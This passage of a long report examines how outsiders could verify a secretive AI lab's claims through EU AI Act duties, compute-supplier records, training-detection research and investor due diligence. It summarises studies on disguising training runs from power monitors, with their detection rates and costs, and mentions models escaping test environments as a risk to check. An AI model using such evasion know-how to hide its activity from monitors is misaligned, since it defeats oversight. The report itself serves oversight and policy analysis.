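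Article 52 puts the duty to notify the Commission on "the relevant provider", and a lab that never places its model on the European market never becomes one. The research exclusions support the same reading. In its guidelines, the Commission expected developers to notify it of models already in training when the rules took effect if they were training them "with a view to" placing them on the market. The Act also defines systemic risk partly by its significant impact on the EU market, which is harder to show for a model that nobody in Europe can use.

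*当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes the Act's treatment of unreleased models as a structural gap. Its example is the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI never meant to release one of them, so the Act's definitions seem not to cover it.

The two sets of arguments are consistent if any developer that plans to place a model on the EU market must give notice as soon as it knows the model will pass the threshold. Every part of Article 52 then has some effect, and a lab with no such plans does not have to give notice. This is probably the best reading, but it is not certain, because the guidelines are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say, has not ruled on the point.

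SSI's duty to notify would then depend on its plans. Its founding statement does not say where it will sell its product. If the rumour of an August 2026 launch was true, the launch was to include Europe and the model exceeded 10^25 operations, SSI should have notified the Commission well before August. A plan that does not specify the product, place or date of release is too vague to prove a breach.

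#### What an outsider would learn

The notice contains little more than an estimate of the computing used, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the lab calculated it. This would help the Commission check the capability claim but not the other four. The notice is confidential, but Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets. An SSI model on that list would be the first official confirmation that the company had trained a model of that size. We could infer much less from its absence, since SSI might have concluded that it owed no notice.

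If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model as a systemic risk on its own initiative and fine the provider, but it would first have to find out that the model existed. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can alert it, as can the press or a member of staff.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they are meeting the Act's requirements. Its safety and security chapter applies to systemic-risk models and deals with development more directly than the Act does. According to Pistillo, who quotes the main passages, signatories promise to:

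- assess and reduce systemic risks along the entire life of the model, including before it reaches the market;
- continue developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable;
- describe in their report on a model how they have used it, including to develop or oversee other models;
- outline how they expect to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

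The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. It also requires a signatory to have its safety framework ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and to give the Commission a copy. A lab that signed and notified would have to give the regulator a kind of document that SSI has never published. But the detailed report on each model is due only before the company places that model on the market, so a lab that never released anything would never have to write one.

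About two dozen companies were on the Commission's first list of signatories to the Code in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. SSI was not on the list, and none of its few announcements since then mentions the Code. The Commission publishes the names, so an outsider can check for changes.

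A signature would be a public promise about models in development, which SSI has not otherwise made in any detail, but it would not settle whether the Act covers SSI. A covered company that does not sign has to explain how it complies by other means, and the Commission warns that the company may receive more requests for information and access.

### What the Commission can demand

Since August 2026, the Commission has had four main powers over providers of general-purpose models. It works through its AI Office.

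- Under Article 91, it can request documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model.
- Under Article 93, it can require a provider to reduce a model's risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include refusing access and giving misleading answers.

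The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the detailed rules for evaluations and fines, which took effect on August 10, 2026 and cover the technical means of access and the choice of experts. According to the law firm CMS, the draft allowed the Commission to require access to source code, model weights and the computers that host the model. This access would reveal far more than an ordinary user could find out, and it would also help verify the behaviour and security claims.

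Fines under Article 101 also have no minimum revenue requirement, unlike those in California and New York. SSI has no known turnover, so the limit would be €15 million rather than 3% of turnover. That is about 0.2% of the money SSI has raised.

The Commission has used the first of these powers. Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. His company represents foreign AI providers in Europe, and he has clients who received requests. According to Huxiu, more than 30 providers got them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the Commission did not publish the full list, so outsiders do not know whether SSI received one. If it did, the Commission must think SSI might be a provider.

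#### Models outside the market

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The guidelines support this for a company that is preparing to enter the market, because they mention requests for access throughout a model's life. But Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission powers only over a provider or its model. If SSI is not a provider, it could refuse a request and argue that the Commission had no authority to make it. A court would then have to decide the question about placing on the market that the notice raises.

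Article 93 is the least useful power here. In September, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This is a serious threat to OpenAI or Anthropic, which have European customers. But the Commission cannot recall a model that never left the lab, and a ban on European sales would not affect a lab that has none. Even a fine might be hard to collect from a lab with no office or known assets in the EU.

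Staffing is another limit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the powers took effect. With more than 30 providers to question, the unit has little reason to spend months arguing over a lab that may be outside the law.

The July 2026 incident shows how much the Commission depends on others to find out what happens inside a lab. The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, which in the Commission's view include cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights, a wider definition than California's. Yet according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

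Gao describes a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI providers, and a form that any person or company can use to complain to the AI Office. An SSI employee who thought the company was secretly serving European users could use the reporting tool. A complaint from someone who knows only that SSI publishes nothing would give the Commission little to act on.

### The 2026 amendments

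The EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, meaning those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, until December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, it postponed them until August 2028. Gao adds that the package banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from December 2, 2026.

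None of this closes the gap for unreleased models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) concluded that the package left the enforcement powers of August 2026 unchanged. The Commission's online text marks every passage the package changed, and Article 52 has no marks. That text is also a more reliable source for the other articles, because many online copies of the Act still have the 2024 wording.

### Three labs

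Whether the Act applies depends on what a lab does with its model. Suppose three American labs have each trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations.

Suppose a lab's researchers train a model in California, test it and use it to write code, and no one in Europe has access. The lab almost certainly has no continuing duties under the Act, because it is doing research and development and has not placed the model on the EU market or put a system into service there. It owes a notice only if it plans a European release, or if the Court of Justice eventually reads Article 52 more broadly than the text suggests. On the public evidence, SSI is in this situation. Its case for having no continuing duties would be weaker if it hired staff in the EU and let them use the model.

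A lab that releases nothing can still fall under the Act if it uses its model to run a service for Europeans. Suppose it screens job applications for German companies, which send in the applications and get back a ranking but never touch the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the lab has placed its model on the market, even if it calls this internal use, because the process is essential to a service for third parties and affects the applicants' rights. Either fact would be enough. The lab must therefore notify the Commission, appoint a representative in the EU and meet the duties for systemic-risk models. Screening applicants is also a high-risk use, although the rules for such uses now start in December 2027.

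The case would be harder to decide if the secret model only helped the lab's engineers improve a separate product. The model would be useful to that product, but the lab could provide the product without it, so "essential" might not fit.

A lab that gives selected European users a trial of its model may be placing it on the market even if it charges nothing, because free supply counts. The purpose of the trial matters more than the price. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, does not treat a product as placed on the market when a company hands over a pre-production version for testing. A lab that hired a few security experts in Amsterdam to look for flaws, under a contract that allowed no other use, would therefore have a good argument that it was still developing the model. If the lab gave fifty European companies access for their ordinary work, it would probably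 have placed the model on the market on the first day, even if it called the trial a "preview". The exclusion in Article 2(8) would not apply, because it does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

California's SB 53 has an express rule for such trials. Whether the EU AI Act covers them depends more on the facts, most of which a secretive lab controls.

The rumour that SSI had privately shown a model to people close to Sutskever would matter under the Act only if some of them had used it in the EU. A trial in Toronto, like the one Globes described, would not count, but the Act can also apply to a lab through a business partner. If SSI licensed its model to an American company that sold a product built on it in the EU, the Commission would treat SSI as the provider, unless SSI had clearly ruled out use there. An investor or journalist who saw such a licence could check whether it rules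 out use in the EU.

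## What chip suppliers and cloud providers can see of a training run

California and the European Commission learn about a large training run mainly when a lab tells them. The lab's chip supplier finds out by delivering the equipment and billing for it. SSI has reportedly relied on Google's chips and is now moving to Nvidia's, so both companies probably know more about the scale of its training than any government does. Neither has published what it knows, and as of December 2026, no American or EU law requires them to report it.

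### What a supplier's records contain

A cloud provider rents out computing power in its data centres. For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues interviewed six providers and read the privacy policies of large and small ones to find out which records providers keep.

| Record | What it shows | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and bills | Type and number of chips, and hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
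| Measurements of the whole cluster | Power use, and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, usually by making its own work slower |
| Measurements of each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Sometimes | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Contents of the work | Code, training data, settings and weights | Normally no | Does not apply |

Cloud providers normally open customers' files only when the law compels them or the cluster needs repair. Some chips also have secure enclaves, which let customers stop the provider from reading their data.

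Cloud bills alone give an upper limit on how much training a lab could have done on the provider's chips. Suppose Google had billed SSI for enough chip-hours for 5 × 10^25 operations since SSI was founded. SSI would not have been able to train a frontier model on Google's chips alone. If the total were 5 × 10^26, SSI might have done one frontier run or thousands of small experiments. Network traffic would help distinguish these cases, because machines working on the same run constantly exchange results.

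### Telling training from other work

Power use rises and falls with each training step, because all the chips calculate at once, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less. In a large run this cycle repeats about once a second. Answering users' questions produces no such steady rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular times.

Researchers have tested several ways of detecting this difference. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings such as power and temperature once a second from sensors built into Nvidia chips, over 1,404 runs. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated readings from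 a meter that measures a whole data centre's power and is outside the operator's control.

| Study | Ordinary training | Disguised training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy in telling training from other work | 43–87% accuracy in the hardest cases | A chip's operator could fake the readings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule | One chip, and an inspector needs physical access |
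| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of runs detected | At least 87% of runs detected over a day, against the best disguise found | Simulated data |

Disguising a training run takes much more time or computing. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, only one disguise defeated the meter, and it raised the computing needed by 93% to 267% in small-scale training. A lab would accept such a burden on a frontier run only if it valued secrecy very highly.

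False alarms may be a bigger problem for a cloud company with thousands of customers. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that was not training. If a provider ran 10,000 jobs, ten of them large training runs, the classifier would probably catch all ten but also flag about 300 others. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest looking first at the few customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

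SSI has no known customers, so nearly all of its computing must be for research. Its supplier would mainly need to work out whether that research included one very large run. That could become harder if, as rumoured, SSI's model updates its own weights while reading a document. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the weight update was the most distinctive feature of training, so such a model might appear to be training whenever anyone used it.

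None of these methods can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that at most the code and data differ.

### The American rules that never took hold

In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced training-run reporting in the United States. Developers had to tell the federal government about any training run above 10^26 operations, how they protected the model, and the results of certain safety tests. Companies also had to report the location of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s at full speed. The rules applied regardless of revenue or release, so they could have covered SSI, which was founded eight months later. The public does not know whether SSI ever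 had anything to report.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, tried to turn the order into regular reporting by proposing a rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. Companies would have had to report every quarter on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on large clusters, including their plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). They would also have had to answer follow-up questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

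Covered companies with no such activity would have had to confirm this each quarter, according to a summary in AGORA, the database of AI laws. That would have been useful with a secretive lab, because a government can punish a false statement more easily than it can work out what a lab's silence means.

In January 2024 the department had also proposed requiring cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large AI models, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). (IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, is rented computing.) The rule would not have covered an American company such as SSI, except perhaps for an account held by its Israeli arm.

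President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before either proposal had become final, and there is no sign that the department has revived them. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) still listed the cloud rule as a proposal. According to the text reproduced by Justia (2024), the cloud rule's identity checks have a separate legal basis in an order that Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could finish that part without a new order.

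#### What is in force in December 2026

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US export rule that took effect on November 19. Companies need a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits it uses for each number. About 750 H100s would reach it, far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

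The rule gives data-centre operators a strong reason to find out who owns their customers. Its purpose, according to BIS (2026), was to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. It does not require anyone to report an American lab's training runs. The rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce, including the export controls on model weights.

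No government requires chip suppliers to report training runs. California's SB 53 requires neither labs nor their chip suppliers to report a large run. The EU's two-week notice rule is the closest in force, but it applies to the developer and may not cover a model that never reaches the European market. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also places its safety duties on AI businesses and does not require their chip suppliers to report training.

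### How a reporting scheme would work

Banks have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed similar rules for companies that supply computing. Heim and colleagues developed the idea further the following year, and asked for suppliers to check what customers tell them and, if necessary, cut off their computing. With SSI as the customer, a scheme that combined the two proposals might work like this:

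1. SSI asks for enough chips to pass a threshold set by the government. The supplier verifies the company's registration, directors and main owners, including anyone who holds at least 25%.
2. SSI declares what it wants the chips for, such as a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. The supplier may ask for proof that SSI has notified the government.
3. During the run, the supplier adds up the chip-hours and checks whether power use and network traffic fit the declaration.
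4. If they do not fit, the supplier asks SSI to explain. It can then report the case, or reduce or stop SSI's access to the chips.

The supplier would never have to read SSI's code or data. To limit what the government learns about customers' business, Heim and colleagues suggest that suppliers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

The identity checks would add little, since everyone knows who SSI is. Egan and Heim designed them largely with foreign militaries in mind. An outsider checking SSI's capability claim would gain much more from the comparison between declared and actual use.

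*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) studies that comparison by measuring the electric current that feeds a chip. One of its detectors learned from data that included no examples of training, disguised or otherwise. This approach suits a lab with unusual methods because the inspector does not have to predict what a forbidden run would look like.

Experience with banks suggests that a reporting scheme needs penalties. Egan and Heim report that US regulators did not enforce the banks' reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Customers also adapted by splitting up cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

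Strict rules in one country could also push customers to data centres elsewhere, so Heim and colleagues regard international agreement as essential. SSI, for example, has an office in Tel Aviv and could rent chips in many countries. An agreement would be easier to enforce while the United States and its allies control the supply of advanced chips.

### Logging training on the chip

Suppliers' records show how much computing a lab used, and Shavit wanted inspectors to be able to find out what a lab did with it. His 2023 proposal would add a logging function to the chips and leave the developer's data and models in its own hands:

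1. At random moments, the chip's built-in control software pauses its work and copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory. The developer keeps the copy, and the chip stores a short digital fingerprint of it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, look for tampering and read the fingerprints. The developer must produce a transcript of a run that would have led to those weights.
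4. Governments track sales of advanced chips so that a developer cannot train on chips the inspectors don't know about.

The moments have to be random because a developer who knew when the next copy was due could load false weights just before it.

Inspectors would not need to look at many chips to catch a very large run. Let *u* be the share of a lab's chips that the run used, and *v* the chance that a chip in the run saved a copy during the month. A randomly chosen chip then holds evidence with probability *q* = *uv*, and *s* chips all miss the run with probability (1 − *q*)^*s*. For a 90% chance of catching it, inspectors need

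*s* = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − *q*).

Suppose a lab owns 100,000 H100s and needs approval to train a model beyond 10^26 operations. Copies saved during the first 10^26 operations are not evidence of a violation, since the lab could have stopped there. Shavit's calculation therefore applies to a run that continues for another 10^26. At full speed, those additional operations would occupy about 39% of the chips for 30 days. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, 95% of the chips in the run will have saved at least one after a month. This makes *q* about 0.37, and inspectors need to examine about five chips a month. If the limit were 10^25 operations, they would need to examine about 62.

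The system would have gaps even if it worked as planned. Shavit acknowledged that labs already owned hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Scientists use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, and he had no reliable way to exempt that work without giving developers a loophole. At first, the guarantee would cover only the chips that a lab agreed to have monitored.

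More than three years later, no chipmaker is known to have built the logging function. Shavit and two co-authors proposed a way to check training data later in 2023, but Heim and colleagues note that it required the developer to show sensitive data to the checker. More recent work has focused on measuring power. Rahman and Tajdari have released a working classifier, but when a lab owns its chips, the classifier can be trusted only if the hardware prevents the lab from faking the readings. An inspector's own probe or meter avoids that problem, but researchers have so far tested these devices on one chip or in simulations, not on a cluster of the size SSI would use for a frontier run.

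### Google, Nvidia and the gaps in SSI's record

SSI could divide a run between suppliers without meaning to hide anything. Suppose it trains a model on Google's chips for 6 × 10^25 operations, then continues on Nvidia's for the same number. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 would make SSI a frontier developer under California law, but neither supplier's records would show a run above the threshold.

Heim and colleagues argue that hiding a run by splitting it among suppliers is difficult, because each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computing as the last. A lab would need more than ten suppliers to keep each share below a threshold set just above existing models. This argument works well for the largest runs, but a lab whose run is slightly above the threshold needs only two suppliers. Suppliers could compare their records to detect the split, although Egan and Heim warn that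 US antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other. They want the government to publish guidance.

It is also unclear who will run SSI's new machines. SiliconANGLE quotes Sutskever telling Bloomberg that SSI would have "access to a big Nvidia computer", which could mean renting or buying. If a cloud company hosts the machines, it will have the bills and the power readings. If SSI buys them and runs its own data centre, Nvidia will know how many chips it delivered, but only SSI will know how it used them. An outsider could still calculate the most computation those chips could have done since delivery. For labs that own their chips, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections by a regulator.

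SSI's suppliers have interests that could affect what they report. Google sells computing to SSI and competes with it through Google DeepMind, and its parent, Alphabet, has reportedly invested in SSI. Nvidia is both an investor and a supplier. Investors and suppliers lose money if their reports lead a regulator to stop a training run. A competitor might be happy to report a rival, but SSI would have good reason not to want Google examining its work. Heim and colleagues warn that close financial ties between a lab and its supplier create unusually strong incentives to collude in false reports, and they call for extra outside scrutiny then.

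The danger is probably greater for suppliers' judgements than for their bills. Alphabet and Nvidia are listed companies, and what they charge SSI goes into audited accounts, so faking an invoice would be risky. Judging that odd power readings did not merit a report would be much less risky. Google may not learn much more from its stake in SSI than from its bills. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*, citing the Financial Times, reported that even SSI's investors had received only limited insight into its research at the time.

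SSI may also find a way to train a strong model with less compute. Sutskever said in late 2024 that AI needed to return to an "age of discovery", and The Decoder reported that SSI was exploring new approaches to building language models. If SSI needed only a tenth of the usual compute, a run of 10^25 operations could produce a model as capable as a typical 10^26 run would. The supplier's records would be accurate but would make SSI look less advanced than it was. Egan and Heim recommend reviewing any threshold regularly for this reason. SSI still plans to increase its compute tenfold, so it evidently does not expect new ideas to replace scale.

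### Which claims a compute record can support

A compute record best supports the capability claim, but only as an upper limit. If SSI said it had never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, complete records from all its suppliers could confirm this. But they could not show that a model trained with fewer operations was unable to break out of a test environment. With Shavit's transcripts, inspectors could also recreate a particular model and test it.

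The process claim also becomes easier to check, since an auditor could compare a lab's dated approvals with the day thousands of chips started working together. The records would not show whether the person who approved the run had read the safety evidence before signing.

A cloud provider can vouch for its locks, guards and firewalls, and can confirm how much data leaves the cluster. Heim and colleagues judged such protection probably adequate against opportunistic thieves but not against government-backed hackers. The provider cannot vouch for how SSI's staff handle passwords or copies of the weights.

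The supplier's contract might help check the insulation claim, because it would show whether SSI has to pay for a fixed amount of computing even if it earns nothing, and whether Nvidia can hold back chips if SSI does not release a product. None of these records supports the behaviour claim.

SSI could let Google and Nvidia confirm just the total chip-hours it has used on each type of chip. Competitors would learn roughly how large its research programme was, but nothing about its methods. Outsiders would then know whether SSI had used enough computing to train a frontier model, which they cannot work out from its funding alone.

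## What investors can check before and after they invest

Alphabet and Nvidia reportedly both invest in SSI and supply it. An investor can ask for things that a supplier has no reason to request, such as test results, an interview with the head of security or a seat on the board. Because SSI has needed their money, investors may get answers that nobody else can.

### Before the money moves

Due diligence is the investigation a buyer makes before signing a contract. In a venture-capital deal, it usually begins with a data room, an online folder of company documents. The folder normally holds accounts, major contracts, staff agreements and a list of shareholders. An investor could also ask for safety test reports and incident records. But the company chooses what goes in the folder, so the investor can't easily tell what is missing.

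In the technical review, the investor's engineers or hired experts question the staff and watch or run a demonstration. They usually check whether the technology works and could make money. They could also test whether a model breaks out of its environment, but only if the investor asks.

The investor then calls people who know the company. Customers are often the most useful, but SSI has none, so the investor would call the founders' former colleagues and people who have left SSI. They may know whether the founders listened to warnings.

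Finally, the company makes representations and warranties in the purchase contract. These are statements of fact, such as that nobody is suing it, with any exceptions listed in an attachment. If a statement is false, the investor can claim damages. This is the best place for a safety question, because the company has to answer precisely and could lose money if its answer is wrong.

### After the investment

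After investing, an investor has rights under its contract and under the law of the state where the company is registered, usually Delaware for venture-backed American companies. The National Venture Capital Association, a trade body, publishes model contracts that many investors adapt. Under its model investors' rights agreement, larger investors receive regular financial statements and may visit the premises, examine the books and question the company's officers. The company can withhold trade secrets that no confidentiality agreement covers, and it can refuse competitors access. An investor in SSI would therefore probably have to sign a confidentiality agreement to see any safety evidence, and SSI might refuse Alphabet access altogether because it is a competitor.

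A director can see far more, because Section 220 of Delaware's corporate law lets directors examine company records for any purpose reasonably related to their position. But directors owe duties to the company, so they can't simply publish what they find. None of SSI's announcements names its directors.

Section 220 also lets any shareholder, however small, demand certain records for a "proper purpose" and sue if the company refuses. Amendments in March 2025 limited most demands to formal documents, such as board minutes, papers prepared for the board and recent accounts. A shareholder would not normally get test logs or emails.

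Concern for the public may not be a proper purpose. In 1971 Charles Pillsbury, who had bought shares in Honeywell to stop it making fragmentation bombs for the Vietnam War, asked for its records. Minnesota's Supreme Court refused because it considered his concern political and unrelated to the value of his shares. But after a listeria outbreak from Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people, a shareholder obtained board minutes that showed no regular discussion of food safety, and in 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a lawsuit against the directors proceed. A shareholder who suspected that SSI's board was ignoring safety would have a similar argument, because safety is central to SSI's business.

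Anyone can buy a copy of a Delaware company's certificate of incorporation from the state. For a venture-backed company, this usually shows the original price of each class of preferred shares, which classes elect directors and which decisions need investors' consent. If SSI is incorporated there, its certificate could help show who appoints its board, which matters both to the insulation claim and to whether Nvidia is an affiliate under California law. It would not include side agreements, such as a promise to buy chips.

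An investor in a lab with no product could put these questions at each stage.

| Stage | Question | Claims it tests | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data room | "Which models have you trained with more than 10^25 operations, and who can use each one today?" | Capability, security | A list too short to explain the chip bills |
| Technical review | "Can our expert choose the tests and run them on your strongest model with its safeguards off?" | Capability, behaviour | A demonstration on a model that the lab picked |
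| Reference calls | To former staff: "Has anyone delayed a training run over safety, and what happened to them?" | Process | Several people who can't remember the subject coming up |
| Warranties | "Will you state in the contract that no model has escaped a test and no outsider has copied your weights?" | Behaviour, security | A refusal without a reason |
| Information rights | "Will you tell us within 15 days about any escape or theft, even if it hurt nobody?" | Behaviour, security | An offer of financial accounts only |
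| Board seat | "Can a director read the safety logs without the chief executive's permission?" | Process | No |
| Terms of the round | "Does anyone's money depend on a launch or on a commitment to buy chips?" | Insulation | Yes, or a refusal to show the other investors' terms |

### What SSI's investors have seen

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that SSI's investors had only limited insight into its research. Drawing on that report, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Co-Founder’s Firm Value Jumps Sixfold After $6 Billion Funding Round* described SSI as "closed-mouthed even with its backers". PYMNTS and The Decoder were both summarising this one story, which relied on unnamed sources, so their agreement is not separate confirmation. They also disagree on the size of that month's funding round, which PYMNTS puts at $6 billion instead of The Decoder's $2 billion.

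If the Financial Times was right, some investors put in very large sums without seeing much. The venture firm Greenoaks led the round with $500 million. The Decoder attributed the valuations of SSI and Thinking Machines largely to their founders' reputations. That is a defensible basis for investing, since Sutskever had helped make several of the field's most important advances. But his record is much stronger evidence that he can build capable models than that SSI's security or internal controls are good.

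Small investors probably saw even less. Globes lists OurCrowd, an Israeli platform through which wealthy individuals invest in start-ups, among SSI's backers. People who invest through such a platform normally depend on the information it passes on.

Nvidia appears to have seen the most. In their July 2026 announcement, Nvidia and SSI mentioned the chipmaker's "rare access" to the research, but did not say who looked, for how long, whether Nvidia ran any tests or whether anyone examined safety. Jensen Huang praised Sutskever's past breakthroughs and looked forward to new ones, but did not describe anything Nvidia had seen at SSI. The announcement uses the phrase "robustly aligned" to describe an aim of SSI's research, not a result Nvidia had checked.

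Nvidia also had commercial reasons to invest. 余 (2026) points out in the Huxiu article *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* that the deal drew SSI away from Google's chips and gave Nvidia a demanding customer for its next generation. The two companies agreed to work together on Nvidia's future computing platforms. 余 suggests that concern for safety and openness may have played a part, since Nvidia announced an alliance to share open-source AI safety tools on the same day. But SSI is one of the least open labs in the industry, so the investment is poor evidence of a commitment to openness.

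### How diligence failed at Theranos

Theranos, a Californian start-up, claimed that it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. It raised more than $700 million between late 2013 and 2015, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its valuation reached $9 billion. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder, kept the devices secret, arguing that competitors would otherwise copy them.

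Some of Theranos's backers asked good questions but went ahead without adequate answers. Walgreens, a pharmacy chain, put in $140 million. According to John Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* (2018), a laboratory consultant working for Walgreens asked to see the Theranos laboratory and compare its results with another laboratory's. Theranos refused and had him excluded from its calls with Walgreens. Walgreens executives worried that CVS, their main rival, would get the deal if they walked away.

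The family of Betsy DeVos, a former US education secretary, invested $100 million in Theranos. Lisa Peterson, who handled the investment, testified at Holmes's trial that her team had been careful not to upset Holmes, because too much checking might have lost them the invitation to invest. Holmes also gave investors a favourable report with the logo of the drug company Pfizer, and admitted in court that she had added the logo herself. Pfizer's reviewer had been unimpressed by Theranos, so a call to the right person there might have stopped an investment.

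Theranos told investors that its revenue would exceed $100 million in 2014. Its actual revenue was a little over $100,000, according to the SEC. In October 2015 John Carreyrou reported in the Wall Street Journal that at the end of 2014 Theranos had used its own device for only 15 of its roughly 240 tests. Two former employees, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, were among his sources and also complained to regulators. Federal inspectors then found failings that put patients in immediate danger.

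In January 2022, a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors and acquitted her of defrauding patients. A judge later sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison.

### How it failed at FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded in 2019. According to the SEC, it raised more than $1.8 billion from shareholders. In January 2022 investors valued it at $32 billion, the same as SSI's last published valuation.

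These investors did more checking than most Theranos investors. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, spent about eight months on due diligence before investing $275 million. It reviewed audited accounts that showed a profit, studied the regulatory risks and interviewed people who knew the company. Matt Huang, whose firm Paradigm invested $278 million, testified that he had worried about the lack of a proper board and the exchange's links with Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. He accepted Bankman-Fried's assurance that Alameda got no special treatment and a promise that a board would come later.

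FTX's software let Alameda borrow almost without limit from the exchange, and Alameda used this to spend customers' deposits. An expert with access to the code could have discovered the arrangement, but the investors did not look there. In November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published details of a leaked Alameda balance sheet. A large part of Alameda's assets was a token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy nine days after the article.

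In 2024, a judge sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison and found that FTX's customers had lost $8 billion and its investors $1.7 billion. Temasek wrote off its entire stake in FTX and later cut the pay of the staff responsible for the investment.

Nobody has accused SSI of fraud, but Theranos and FTX show that skilled investors can miss a false claim at the centre of a business, even when all their money depends on it. The two cases can't show how often diligence works, because they are famous for having failed. Investors have less reason to test a safety claim, since it usually matters less to their returns. Leaks and former employees exposed both companies, and SSI's small staff makes a leak or a former employee speaking out less likely.

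### What investors stand to lose

Shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Suppose a lab is worth $32 billion and a six-month delay for safety work would reduce its value by 10%, or $3.2 billion. Suppose the delay would also remove a 2% chance of an accident that destroys the company and does $500 billion of damage to other people.

Avoiding the accident is worth 2% of $32 billion, or $0.64 billion, to the shareholders together. The delay costs them five times that, so they would rather go ahead. Avoiding the accident is worth 2% of $500 billion, or $10 billion, to everybody else. A lab that did what its shareholders wanted would therefore make the wrong choice for society, even if they all understood the risk perfectly.

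Some investors could lose more than the value of their shares. A catastrophe at SSI could bring strict rules on the whole industry and hurt Nvidia's sales everywhere. A pension fund that owns a slice of the entire economy would also suffer from widespread damage. These interests narrow the gap, but a venture fund that profits from a few large successes has little exposure to such wider losses.

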